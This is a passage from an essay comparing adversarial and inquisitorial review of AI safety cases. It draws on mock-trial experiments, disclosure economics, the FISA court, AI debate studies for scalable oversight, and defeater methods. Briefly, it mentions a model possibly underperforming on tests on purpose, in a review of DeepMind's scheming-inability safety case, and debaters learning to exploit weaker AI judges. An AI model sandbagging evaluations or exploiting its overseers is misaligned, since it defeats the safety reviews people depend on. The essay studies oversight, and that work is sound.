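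Students who expected guilt convicted more often when they had heard a single presenter. The difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating half of the evidence. Students who did not expect guilt reached similar verdicts whether or not they had heard a single presenter.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest in *Book Review* that people expect advocates to be biased and discount what they say, but assume that a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically. If they are right, a safety case written like a neutral technical report could mislead a reviewer more than one that openly reads like a lawyer's brief.

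Damaska accepted the result but thought the researchers had misdescribed it. The students took the 50 statements as true, so they were in effect hearing closing arguments, with no evidence to weigh. They also sat passively in both versions, whereas an inquisitorial judge asks the questions. The case had no verdict known to be correct, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right. In Damaska's view, the experiment shows only that in close cases two people summing up counteract an expectation of guilt better than one person does. He proposed a test in which witnesses would watch a film of a staged crime and judges would question them under each procedure. The researchers could then check the judges' findings against the film.

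Two of these objections matter less for safety cases than for courts. A reviewer often reads finished results and questions no one, so an experiment on two ways of summing up is fairly close to the reviewer's situation. The lack of a correct answer is more serious, because a reviewer who has overcome a first impression may still be wrong.

### How advocates search for evidence

A year later, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers rather than the judge. They had 104 first-year law students prepare a similar case by buying facts, each costing more than the last. Half of the students represented a client and expected to earn more if the client won. The others had to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers set the share of favorable facts each student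 found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

When only 25% of the facts favored their side, the advocates searched harder than the neutral lawyers, buying 26 facts on average compared with about 20. The two groups did not reliably differ when the facts were balanced or favorable. When the students chose what to show the judge, the advocates left out nearly everything unfavorable, while the neutral lawyers passed on roughly the mix they had found.

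The researchers then paired the students' choices to work out what a judge would have heard from both lawyers together. The table shows the share of facts favoring the party represented by the advocate in the middle arrangement.

| Favorable share of the facts found | Two neutral lawyers | One advocate, one neutral lawyer | Two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
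| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

A safety review with a neutral outside evaluator resembles the middle arrangement, because the developer argues for the model and the evaluator tries to be fair. In the experiment, that arrangement always made the advocate's side look better than the facts did. Replacing the neutral lawyer with an opponent removed the bias when the facts were balanced. When the facts were uneven, the judge heard too much evidence for the weaker side, whose advocate had worked hard to find it. If this carried over to safety reviews, an opponent would make a mostly safe model look more dangerous than it is, and a developer with mostly bad evidence would do about as well against an opponent as with a neutral evaluator.

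Lind and colleagues see a use for this bias toward the side with weaker evidence. If the first facts found favor one side by chance, neutral lawyers pass the error on, while advocates partly correct it. But if the facts favor one side because it is right, the bias keeps the judge from seeing how strong that side's case is.

They also suggest that the middle arrangement, in which only one side has an advocate, suits a policy of always favoring one party, such as criminal defendants. Safety review uses it to favor the developer, although the burden of proof is there to protect the public. If only one side can have an advocate, their results are a reason to give the critics one, perhaps by commissioning a third party to argue that the system is unsafe. The developer would still argue its own case, so in practice there would be two advocates.

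The figures come from only five to ten pairs in each condition and count facts regardless of their importance. The researchers matched many of the pairs afterward, so the members of a pair had not necessarily worked against each other. Opposing advocates changed the mix of facts the judge received but did not increase the number, which averaged between 18 and 20 different facts in every arrangement.

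Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would search so hard in a losing case. The students had only one case, while a busy lawyer might settle a losing case and work on a more promising one. An AI developer is closer to the students. It may have invested heavily in one flagship model, so disappointing test results give it a strong reason to keep testing until it gets better ones. An outside critic with several models to examine is more like the busy lawyer.

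Student advocates who expected to face another advocate disclosed slightly more unfavorable facts than those who expected a neutral lawyer. Lind and colleagues think the more combative students misread some bad facts as good ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that lawyers prefer to mention a weakness first when they know the other side will reveal it, as defense lawyers do when they ask their own clients about past convictions. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, a developer who expects a competent critic might write a more candid safety case.

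### Witnesses and hidden facts

Damaska worried that a witness who rehearses with a lawyer may pick up what the lawyer hopes to hear, fill gaps in memory to match, and later mistake the additions for real memories.

Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1980 in two studies, with 52 psychology students as witnesses in the first and 51 in the second. The witnesses watched a film of a fight, talked to a student playing either a partisan or a neutral lawyer, and testified a week after seeing the film. In both studies, witnesses who had talked to a partisan lawyer shaded their testimony toward that lawyer's client. The testimony influenced listeners who had not seen the film, including their judgment of who was responsible. But partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often got testimony that hurt their own clients.

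None of these lawyers had any training, and a professional might have had more influence. The people most like witnesses in a safety review are the engineers and red-team members the developer interviews while writing the safety case. By the time a reviewer talks to them, they may sincerely remember the tests as more reassuring than they first seemed. A critic who interviewed them first could shift their memories the other way.

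Michael Block and colleagues (2000) ran an experiment on disputes in which one party has a fact to hide. That player, whom they called Mr. Wrong, deserved to lose and knew something that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the evidence while a referee sat silently. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the whole inquiry and the parties only answered questions.

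The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when his opponent, Mr. Right, had a clue about what the fact was. An outside critic of an AI model who sees only the published safety case is in Mr. Right's position in the first situation, and a regulator with the power to ask questions would probably achieve more. Some programmers at QNX knew that colleagues sometimes skipped the code check, and a critic with that kind of clue would be in the second situation.

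### Who speaks last

The order in which the two sides speak may influence the result. In the 1972 experiment, whichever side spoke last had the greater effect. Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* describes a more recent mock trial with a similar result. When jurors heard the incriminating evidence first and the exonerating evidence last, 32% convicted, compared with 40% when the two kinds were mixed. Jurors who stated a leaning halfway through showed no sign of becoming attached to it, though the researchers had expected them to.

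Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, thought that the earlier experiments had not followed courtroom practice closely enough. In an experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial, the evidence presented first had the advantage.

A safety reviewer normally reads the developer's document first and any objections later. These experiments do not establish which side that order favors, but the eight-point percentage difference in the mock trial suggests that the order could matter in a close case. People who had stated an early opinion could still change it, which is somewhat reassuring.

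### Why opponents might bring out the truth

Economists ask what each party gains by showing or hiding evidence. Their models usually assume that a party can hide a document but not forge one.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) showed that a very suspicious judge may not need a second party. Suppose a test gives every model a safety score from 1 to 10, and the judge knows that the developer has seen the score. A developer with a 10 will show it. A developer with a 9 will then show it too, because the judge would otherwise assume a lower score. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. But the judge has to know what information the developer has and assume the worst when the developer is silent. In laboratory versions of this game, players in the judge's role are too trusting, and players with middling results often keep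 quiet.

Milgrom and Roberts also considered a naive judge, who believes the evidence presented and never wonders what is missing. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) summarizes their finding that even this judge makes a fully informed decision if the parties' interests conflict enough. A wrong decision would hurt one of the parties, who can prevent it by producing the missing evidence. This works only if that party has the evidence, and in a safety review the developer usually has it.

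Boudreau and McCubbins tested a harder situation, in which the parties could lie. Students answered two-choice math problems from a college entrance test, earning 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two of them saw the solution and told the rest which answer to pick. One of these "experts" gained if the rest got it right and the other gained if they got it wrong, but the students receiving the advice didn't know which expert was which.

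The listeners did better with the experts' advice than a control group did alone, although in theory they should have ignored both experts. The experts told the truth more often than theory predicted, and listeners sensibly trusted an answer when both gave it. Penalties for lying and a threat of verification helped further. So did letting the experts exchange reasons, even though in that version they always disagreed about the answer. For a safety reviewer, the points on which a developer and a hostile critic agree may be the most trustworthy, and where they disagree, their reasons are more useful than their verdicts.

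Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares two advocates with an investigator who is as well informed as the advocates are on average, and finds the advocates strictly better. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A neutral investigator has a 50% chance of finding out which, and otherwise guesses, so the investigator is right 75% of the time. Now suppose the developer has an 80% chance of finding out and a critic has a 20% chance, which also averages 50%. Each shows the proof only if it helps their side.

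If neither side shows proof, the judge should conclude that the model is unsafe, because a developer with a safe model would probably have proved it. The judge will be right about every unsafe model and 80% of the safe ones, or 90% overall. A judge who tossed a coin when neither side had proof would be right only 75% of the time, no better than the investigator.

So the whole gain in the example comes from how the judge treats silence. The critic adds nothing, because the judge would call an unsafe model unsafe even without the critic's proof. To that extent, the example is a better argument for placing the burden of proof on the party that knows more than for hiring a critic. Safety reviewers already place that burden on the developer, but a developer always presents some evidence, so the reviewer must notice that a particular test is missing from a long document.

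People also seem to be bad at drawing conclusions from silence. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's prediction on disputes in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Contrary to that prediction, inquisitorial referees decided these disputes more accurately than adversarial referees did.

### Paying people to look

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) gave a different reason for using advocates, which concerns effort. Suppose a regulator can release a model widely, withdraw it, or leave it in a limited trial. Somebody has to look for evidence that the model is safe and evidence that it is dangerous. Each search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The regulator cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on the final decision. If the searches find only evidence of safety, the regulator releases the model,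 and if they find only evidence of danger, it withdraws the model. If they find neither kind or both, the trial continues.

A neutral investigator who earned money when the trial continued could simply do nothing. The regulator therefore has to offer a reward *w* for evidence that changes the decision. One search is worth *xw* − *K* on average. Two searches are worth 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K*, because the investigator loses the reward if both succeed. The second search pays only if

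*x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* ≥ *K*

If *x* is one half or more, no reward is large enough, because the second search is then at least as likely to lose the investigator a reward from the first as to gain one. This assumes that the investigator decides on both searches at the start. One who already had evidence of danger would stop, since searching further could only lose the reward.

Hiring two advocates avoids this problem. The regulator pays one if the model goes on wide release and the other if it is withdrawn. Each wins by finding evidence when the other does not, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*), so a reward of *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)) is enough to make the search worthwhile. If *x* is 0.3, the regulator expects to pay the two advocates 2*K* in total, exactly what the searches cost. It would have to pay the neutral investigator an average of 3.5*K* for the same work.

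The advantage disappears if the regulator can see the work. A regulator who can read an evaluator's test logs can pay for the tests directly, whatever the results, and many AI evaluations leave such records. The regulator can less easily see whether someone thought hard about an unlisted danger, so advocates may be more useful for that work. The theory also predicts that advocates will produce more compromises, and Block and Parker's adversarial referees did tend to divide the disputed stake more evenly.

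Often a critic has no evidence and can only question the developer's. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a party who shows the judge one piece of evidence and may be hiding another that would settle the matter. An opponent's questions sometimes expose a dishonest party and sometimes make an honest one look dishonest. In their illustration, questioning alone replaces some mistakes in the party's favor with mistakes against it, without reducing the judge's errors. The party then has less reason to gather evidence, because even honest evidence may fail, so decisions get worse overall.

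If the party's own lawyer has a right to reply to the questions, the judge makes fewer mistakes with whatever evidence the party has gathered, although the party still has less reason to gather it. In a safety review, letting the developer answer a critic is therefore useful to the reviewer as well as fair to the developer.

### A court that hears mainly the government

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, is probably the best-known court that usually hears only one side. When the government wants to wiretap someone it suspects of working for a foreign power, its lawyers apply in secret to one of the court's judges. The target does not know about the application and has no lawyer there.

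Up to 2012 the court had refused only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. That low rate alone does not show bias, since the government might bring only strong cases. The judges are evidently not passive, since the court's presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions.

But questions did not expose the flaws in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. There were four applications in 2016 and 2017, each approved by a different judge. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. Among other things, the applications left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The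 department later conceded that the last two applications had lacked sufficient grounds. Its lawyers had a duty to disclose unfavorable facts, but the FBI had not given them all of them.

Congress had tried to supply some opposition in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which requires the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers, called *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"). The court must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. The adviser may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain technology, but does not represent the target.

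The public record of the advisers' effect consists of a few rulings. In 2015 an adviser argued that the FBI should not search a foreign-intelligence database for evidence of ordinary crimes as freely as it did, and the court disagreed. In 2018 advisers objected to the FBI's procedures for searching such data for information about Americans. The court found the procedures deficient, a review court largely agreed in 2019, and the FBI had to change how it recorded its searches. Advisers can evidently influence a legal ruling, but nobody can say how the judges would have ruled without them.

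No adviser took part in the Page applications, which appeared to raise questions of fact rather than new law. An adviser probably would not have noticed the omissions just by reading the applications. The inspector general's staff found them after examining more than a million records and interviewing over a hundred people. A critic who receives only the safety case would have much the same difficulty finding what it omits.

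### Where a safety review differs from a trial

In an ordinary lawsuit, both parties usually know something about what happened, and each can look for witnesses. But the developer of an unreleased AI model has nearly all the evidence about it, including the model itself. A critic's contribution therefore depends more on access to that evidence than on skill in argument, and someone other than the developer has to decide what the critic may see.

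Money is also a larger problem in adversarial procedure. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but that inquisitorial procedure may still be better. The state can control all the spending on an inquisitorial investigation, while each party's wealth limits what it can spend in an adversarial one. Similarly, an AI company can assign a hundred engineers to defend a model when its critic has only two.

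A critic would also come to believe their own argument. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how people interpret the evidence and what they believe, much as it did for the law students Spamann assigned to opposite sides. A reviewer therefore can't treat a critic's sincere alarm or a developer's sincere confidence as independent evidence of how safe the system is.

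The largest difference between a criminal trial and a safety review is the question to be decided. A criminal court asks whether someone did something, and a single document or witness can often settle it. A safety reviewer has to judge the probability of a future catastrophe, and no document proves that it is 0.05% rather than 0.5%. The naive judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model could rely on the injured party to produce the decisive fact, but a safety reviewer may hear every relevant fact and still have to choose between two interpretations.

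Advocates have some reason to choose extreme interpretations of the evidence. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb and Ganglmair) models parties who each offer the court an interpretation of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. In the model, the resulting decisions favor the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court, which relies on the most favorable evidence from each side, with an inquisitorial court, which takes the average of a neutral sample. The parties have better information than the inquisitorial investigator, who is neutral, and neither system is always better.

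Suppose the evidence supports a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, which is under the 0.1% limit in the small safety case. The developer argues for 0.01% and the critic for 10%. A reviewer who takes the midpoint gets about 5%, and one who takes the midpoint in orders of magnitude gets about 0.3%, so both reject a model that meets the limit. If the developer instead argues for one in a billion, the second reviewer's figure falls to 0.001%, which is under the limit, even though neither advocate has added any evidence. Froeb and Ganglmair find that the bias disappears as evidence accumulates, or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits the evidence. For catastrophes that have never happened, that evidence may take a long time to accumulate.

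## Experiments with judges who hear one or two AI advocates

Damaska complained that the courtroom experiments had no verdict known to be correct. AI researchers have since run experiments in which a judge hears one advocate or two opposed ones and then answers a question whose correct answer is known. They want to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, a problem called scalable oversight. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which the judge hears and questions a single advocate.

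An ordinary safety case review is closer to consultancy, and adding a critic would make it more like a debate. The comparison is loose because most judges in these experiments are not experts, and they choose between two answers instead of estimating a small risk.

### Questions about a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges difficult questions about science fiction stories. The advocates, mostly members of New York University's debate team, could read the story. The judges saw only the advocates' arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. In a debate, two advocates defended opposing answers. In a consultancy, the researchers randomly assigned a single advocate one of the two answers, so the advocate was wrong half the time.

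*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but had AI models do all the arguing. For each argument, the model wrote sixteen drafts and the researchers used the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the two studies.

| Advocates and judges | One advocate | Two advocates |
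|---|---|---|
| Human advocates, human judges (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 as advocate, human judges (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as advocate, human judges (2024) | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as advocate, AI judges (2024) | 54% | 76% |

A second advocate clearly helped judges in three of the four comparisons. The exception is probably because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers in 2023. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer alone, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one alone. Human advocates who defended the wrong answer alone fooled their judges 40% of the time.

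Judges did worse with one human advocate even though they saw more of the story. Lone advocates revealed 5.8% of it on average, while opposing advocates revealed 3.5% between them. In about half of the mistaken judgments after hearing one advocate, the judge had failed to get a dishonest advocate to reveal the key passage. Mistakes after debates often happened because the honest advocate had overlooked useful evidence. A quarter of the mistaken debate judgments came after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. This is another reason to let a developer and a critic answer each other.

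Debate also affected judges' confidence. When Michael and colleagues' judges were less than 90% sure, they tended to be overconfident after hearing one human advocate and underconfident after hearing two. Above 90%, they were overconfident either way. Khan and colleagues also found that people's stated confidence matched their accuracy better after debates. These results are fairly direct evidence that one-sided argument makes people too sure of their answers. However, these judges faced an advocate who was deliberately lying half the time, which safety reviewers usually don't.

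In the 2024 study, letting people question the two debaters did not make their judgments more accurate. Asking an AI judge for several verdicts and taking the majority improved accuracy after debates but slightly reduced it after consultancies, presumably because the same persuasive argument misled the judge in most of its verdicts. Similarly, several reviewers who read the same one-sided safety case could all miss what it leaves out.

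AI judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues made lone advocates more persuasive, but more accurate as they made both debaters more persuasive. If the same happened with safety cases, one-sided reviews would become less reliable as developers got better at writing the cases.

When the researchers removed the verified quotations, accuracy fell in both arrangements, because an advocate with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that supported its answer. A safety reviewer would likewise need some assurance that the logs and test results both sides cite are genuine.

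In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, with AI models as both advocates and judges. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. When only the advocates could see an article containing the answer, most judges also did better after a debate than they did alone. But on mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions, where judges had the same information as the advocates, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone, and the weakest judge did worse with it.

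Judges who could read the article themselves did best. A regulator with the staff to examine a model directly would probably learn more that way than by listening to two parties argue about it. Few regulators could check every claim in a safety case this way, so they would still depend on what others told them.

### When the advocate is usually right

Consultancy is easy to beat if the advocate is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) mentions this condition in its summary of the three studies above. The condition matters for safety cases because most models that developers submit for review may well be safe enough, in which case a reviewer who believed every developer would usually be right.

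Kenton and colleagues came closer to this situation by separately analysing the sessions in which the advocate defended the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A lone advocate convinced the judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, judges became much better at noticing wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Their overall accuracy did not improve consistently, and it was lower on the tasks with a hidden article.

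*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested people under similar conditions. For the first experiment, detailed in a longer version of the paper (Recchia and colleagues, 2025), the researchers recruited 192 people online and asked each of them four two-choice questions, one each about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was right for three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

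People were right 55% of the time on their own. After talking to the model, those who had not read the arguments were right 69% of the time and those who had were right 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have beaten the average in both groups.

Reading both sides did make people significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, and the researchers did not find a matching loss on the questions that it got right. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Perhaps the arguments also improved accuracy overall and the experiment was too small to show it. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 16 percentage points on those and no change on the rest would produce the whole difference between 69% and 73%.

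The arguments did not improve people's stated probabilities. On a squared-error score, where lower is better, people who read both sides scored 0.376 and those who read no arguments scored 0.329. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who read no arguments trusted the model more, which improved their scores because the model was usually right. In such a setting, trusting an advocate too readily can produce a better average score than questioning it.

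### Why a large gain can disappear from the average

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 safety cases, 20 of which have a serious flaw, first as they stand and then with a set of objections attached. The numbers are invented.

| | Without objections | With objections |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed cases caught, out of 20 | 4 | 14 |
| Sound cases accepted, out of 980 | 960 | 950 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 964 | 964 |

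With the objections, reviewers catch 70% of the flawed cases instead of 20%, but accept 96.9% of the sound ones instead of 98.0%. The gain is about fifty times as large as the loss, but there are 49 times as many sound cases as flawed ones, so overall accuracy stays about the same.

More generally, let *f* be the share of cases that are flawed, *g* the increase in the share of flawed cases caught, and *d* the decrease in the share of sound cases accepted. Overall accuracy changes by

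*f* × *g* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

When a quarter of the cases are flawed, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, a loss of about 17 points on the sound cases cancels a gain of 50 points on the flawed ones. When only 2% are flawed, a loss of one point is enough to cancel that gain, and an experimenter could easily miss a loss that small.

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a safety review. A reviewer who accepted all 1,000 cases without reading them would be right 980 times, more often than either group in the table, and would miss every flaw.

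Accepting a flawed case also does about 50 times as much expected harm as rejecting a sound one, assuming, as before, that a flawed argument carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and that a catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as withholding the model. If a rejected sound case counts as 1 and a missed flaw as 50, the total is 820 for reviewers without objections, who miss 16 flaws and reject 20 sound cases. It is 330 for reviewers with objections, who miss 6 and reject 30. The objections reduce the expected harm by 60% without changing the number of correct decisions.

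Opposing advocates would be worth having even if they made reviewers much more suspicious. They expose ten more flaws, which prevents as much harm as rejecting 500 sound cases would cause. The advocates would therefore do more harm than good only if reviewers rejected more than 500 additional sound cases. That limit would be higher if reviewers asked for more tests in those cases instead of rejecting them.

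The conclusion depends on how dangerous the flaws are. If a typical flaw left only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, missing one would do no more harm than withholding a sound model, and the objections in the table would provide no benefit. A reviewer of a low-risk product could reasonably decide that hearing the other side isn't worth the delays. For a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, an experiment that finds "no overall advantage" for opposing arguments may have measured the wrong thing.

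### Confidence after checking

The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and a chance to check the answers. They hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, then a second after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and a third after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

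The list did not help, since people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Ten other people who did their own research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but GPT-4's help evidently did not make a large difference.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The rise was smaller for wrong answers, so the research helped somewhat. But many people who found nothing to contradict the answer treated that as confirmation. One accepted a wrong answer about hearsay evidence because they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". In the second part of the experiment, confidence still rose despite a $15 bonus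 for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Some of the extra confidence may have been reasonable, because the model was usually right and people couldn't tell which questions were the exceptions. But many of them may have had little chance of finding a mistake. Experts who looked at GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would help a non-expert discover the error. A safety reviewer who mainly checks what the developer recommends checking could become more confident for equally weak reasons.

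An earlier study had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts of the general-knowledge questions and found that conversations ending in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those ending in a wrong one, and that people did best when they asked the model nothing.

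Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People who did this would score higher than either they or the model would alone, even if they never caught the model in a mistake. The transcripts don't show whether this happened, because people also ask more about questions they find hard, and questions about long stories did not show the same pattern. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the method works only while people know things that the model does not. Similarly, a safety reviewer is useful when they know something the developer missed, but has little to add about the parts of the safety case that they have to take on trust.

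In the first experiment, people answered correctly in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together the right answer from several replies. The researchers warn that this might not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. A developer's safety case may give a questioner just as few inconsistencies to find, because several people have usually edited it for consistency.

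### Results from 2025 and 2026

The judges in the story experiments began with no opinion because they could not know the plot, but a safety reviewer may begin with a strong one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims about which people already had beliefs. Both human and AI judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and the human judges were correct about 70% of the time after debates.

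Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people's judgments about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Some people read a debate and others dealt with a single advocate, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing in both cases. The researchers arranged for about half of each group to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate. It went from 51% to 49% among people who dealt with a single advocate, even though the advocate made them more confident.

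The benefit of debate was probably smaller than the rise suggests, because people who start at 41% accuracy would reach 50% by guessing at random. Even after the debate, they did only a little better than chance. But the result on confidence resembles the bias that a safety case might cause in its readers.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. When they combined people's separate verdicts after a debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. A review committee might therefore benefit from recording each member's judgment before the members talk, although this experiment did not test the order directly.

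AI judges benefited less reliably. When judges were assigned no initial belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a copy that alone held the wrong answer. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. A regulator who uses AI models to help review safety cases can't assume they will respond to opposing arguments as people do, and several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several reviewers.

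Debate may also become less dependable as the systems under review improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight, in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system. All four succeeded less often as the gap grew. Carro and colleagues mention that AI debaters trained to win over a weaker AI judge also learn to exploit its weaknesses. Professional advocates who appear before the same safety reviewers year after year might learn to do this too.

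Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weaker AI judge grade a stronger model's answers. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the results, it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is another reason to give a critic access to the model.

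## Writing objections into the safety case itself

A second advocate needs money, time and access to the model. A cheaper remedy is to have the author write down reasons the safety case might be wrong and address each one. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. Recording them probably helps authors find flaws, but it can also make the finished document more convincing than it should be.

### Three kinds of defeater

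A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might not follow even if the evidence is sound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) raises objections of all three kinds.

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm only if it had a basic awareness of its own situation and could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that the model fell short. DeepMind reasoned partly that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so.

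| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | The reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had to act covertly for that to happen. |
| Undermining | The test results | DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't doing badly on purpose. |
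| Undercutting | The step from the test results to the conclusion that the model lacks dangerous abilities | The tests covered behavior in particular tasks, and the model might have abilities that those tasks do not bring out. |

Each kind of defeater needs a different answer. A developer who suspects that a model did badly on purpose can look for signs of this and retest the model. Rerunning the same tests would not answer the undercutting defeater, because a model could fail them every time and still have an ability they don't cover.

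A defeater also has to be specific. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that several published examples amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form on which the author records what the defeater challenges, who raised it, when it applies, how the company has responded and what risk remains. One of their examples concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. Its safety case relied on the sensors to back one another up. The defeater is that combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse, which is specific enough for an engineer to investigate.

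### Removing doubts one at a time

People usually support a claim by collecting evidence for it. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, suggested basing confidence on eliminating reasons for doubt instead, and in 2015 the three developed the idea into a method called eliminative argumentation. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, evidence supports a claim only by removing a reason to doubt it.

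In the small AI safety case, the author would start with the claim that customers cannot use the model to take down a power grid, then list ways it could be false. One is that the model can find weaknesses in the software that controls a grid. The author would answer with the test report, in which the model failed every task, but would then have to question the report. The model may have had the ability without showing it, though the extra training partly removes this doubt. Finally, the author would question the inference, because the red team may have overlooked a method of attack. Nothing in the safety case removes that doubt, so it stays open.

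The author can't continue forever, so the method includes markers that end a branch. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes one of them, "Is OK", which marks an inference that is true by definition and so leaves nothing to doubt.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, which in the example would be two out of three. The count is useful for tracking progress, but it isn't a probability or a sound way to compare authors. An author who lists two easy doubts and eliminates both has a perfect score, while a more careful author who eliminates nine out of twelve does not. The count also leaves out any danger nobody thought of, such as the electric shock missing from the insulin pump's hazard log.

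### What happened at QNX

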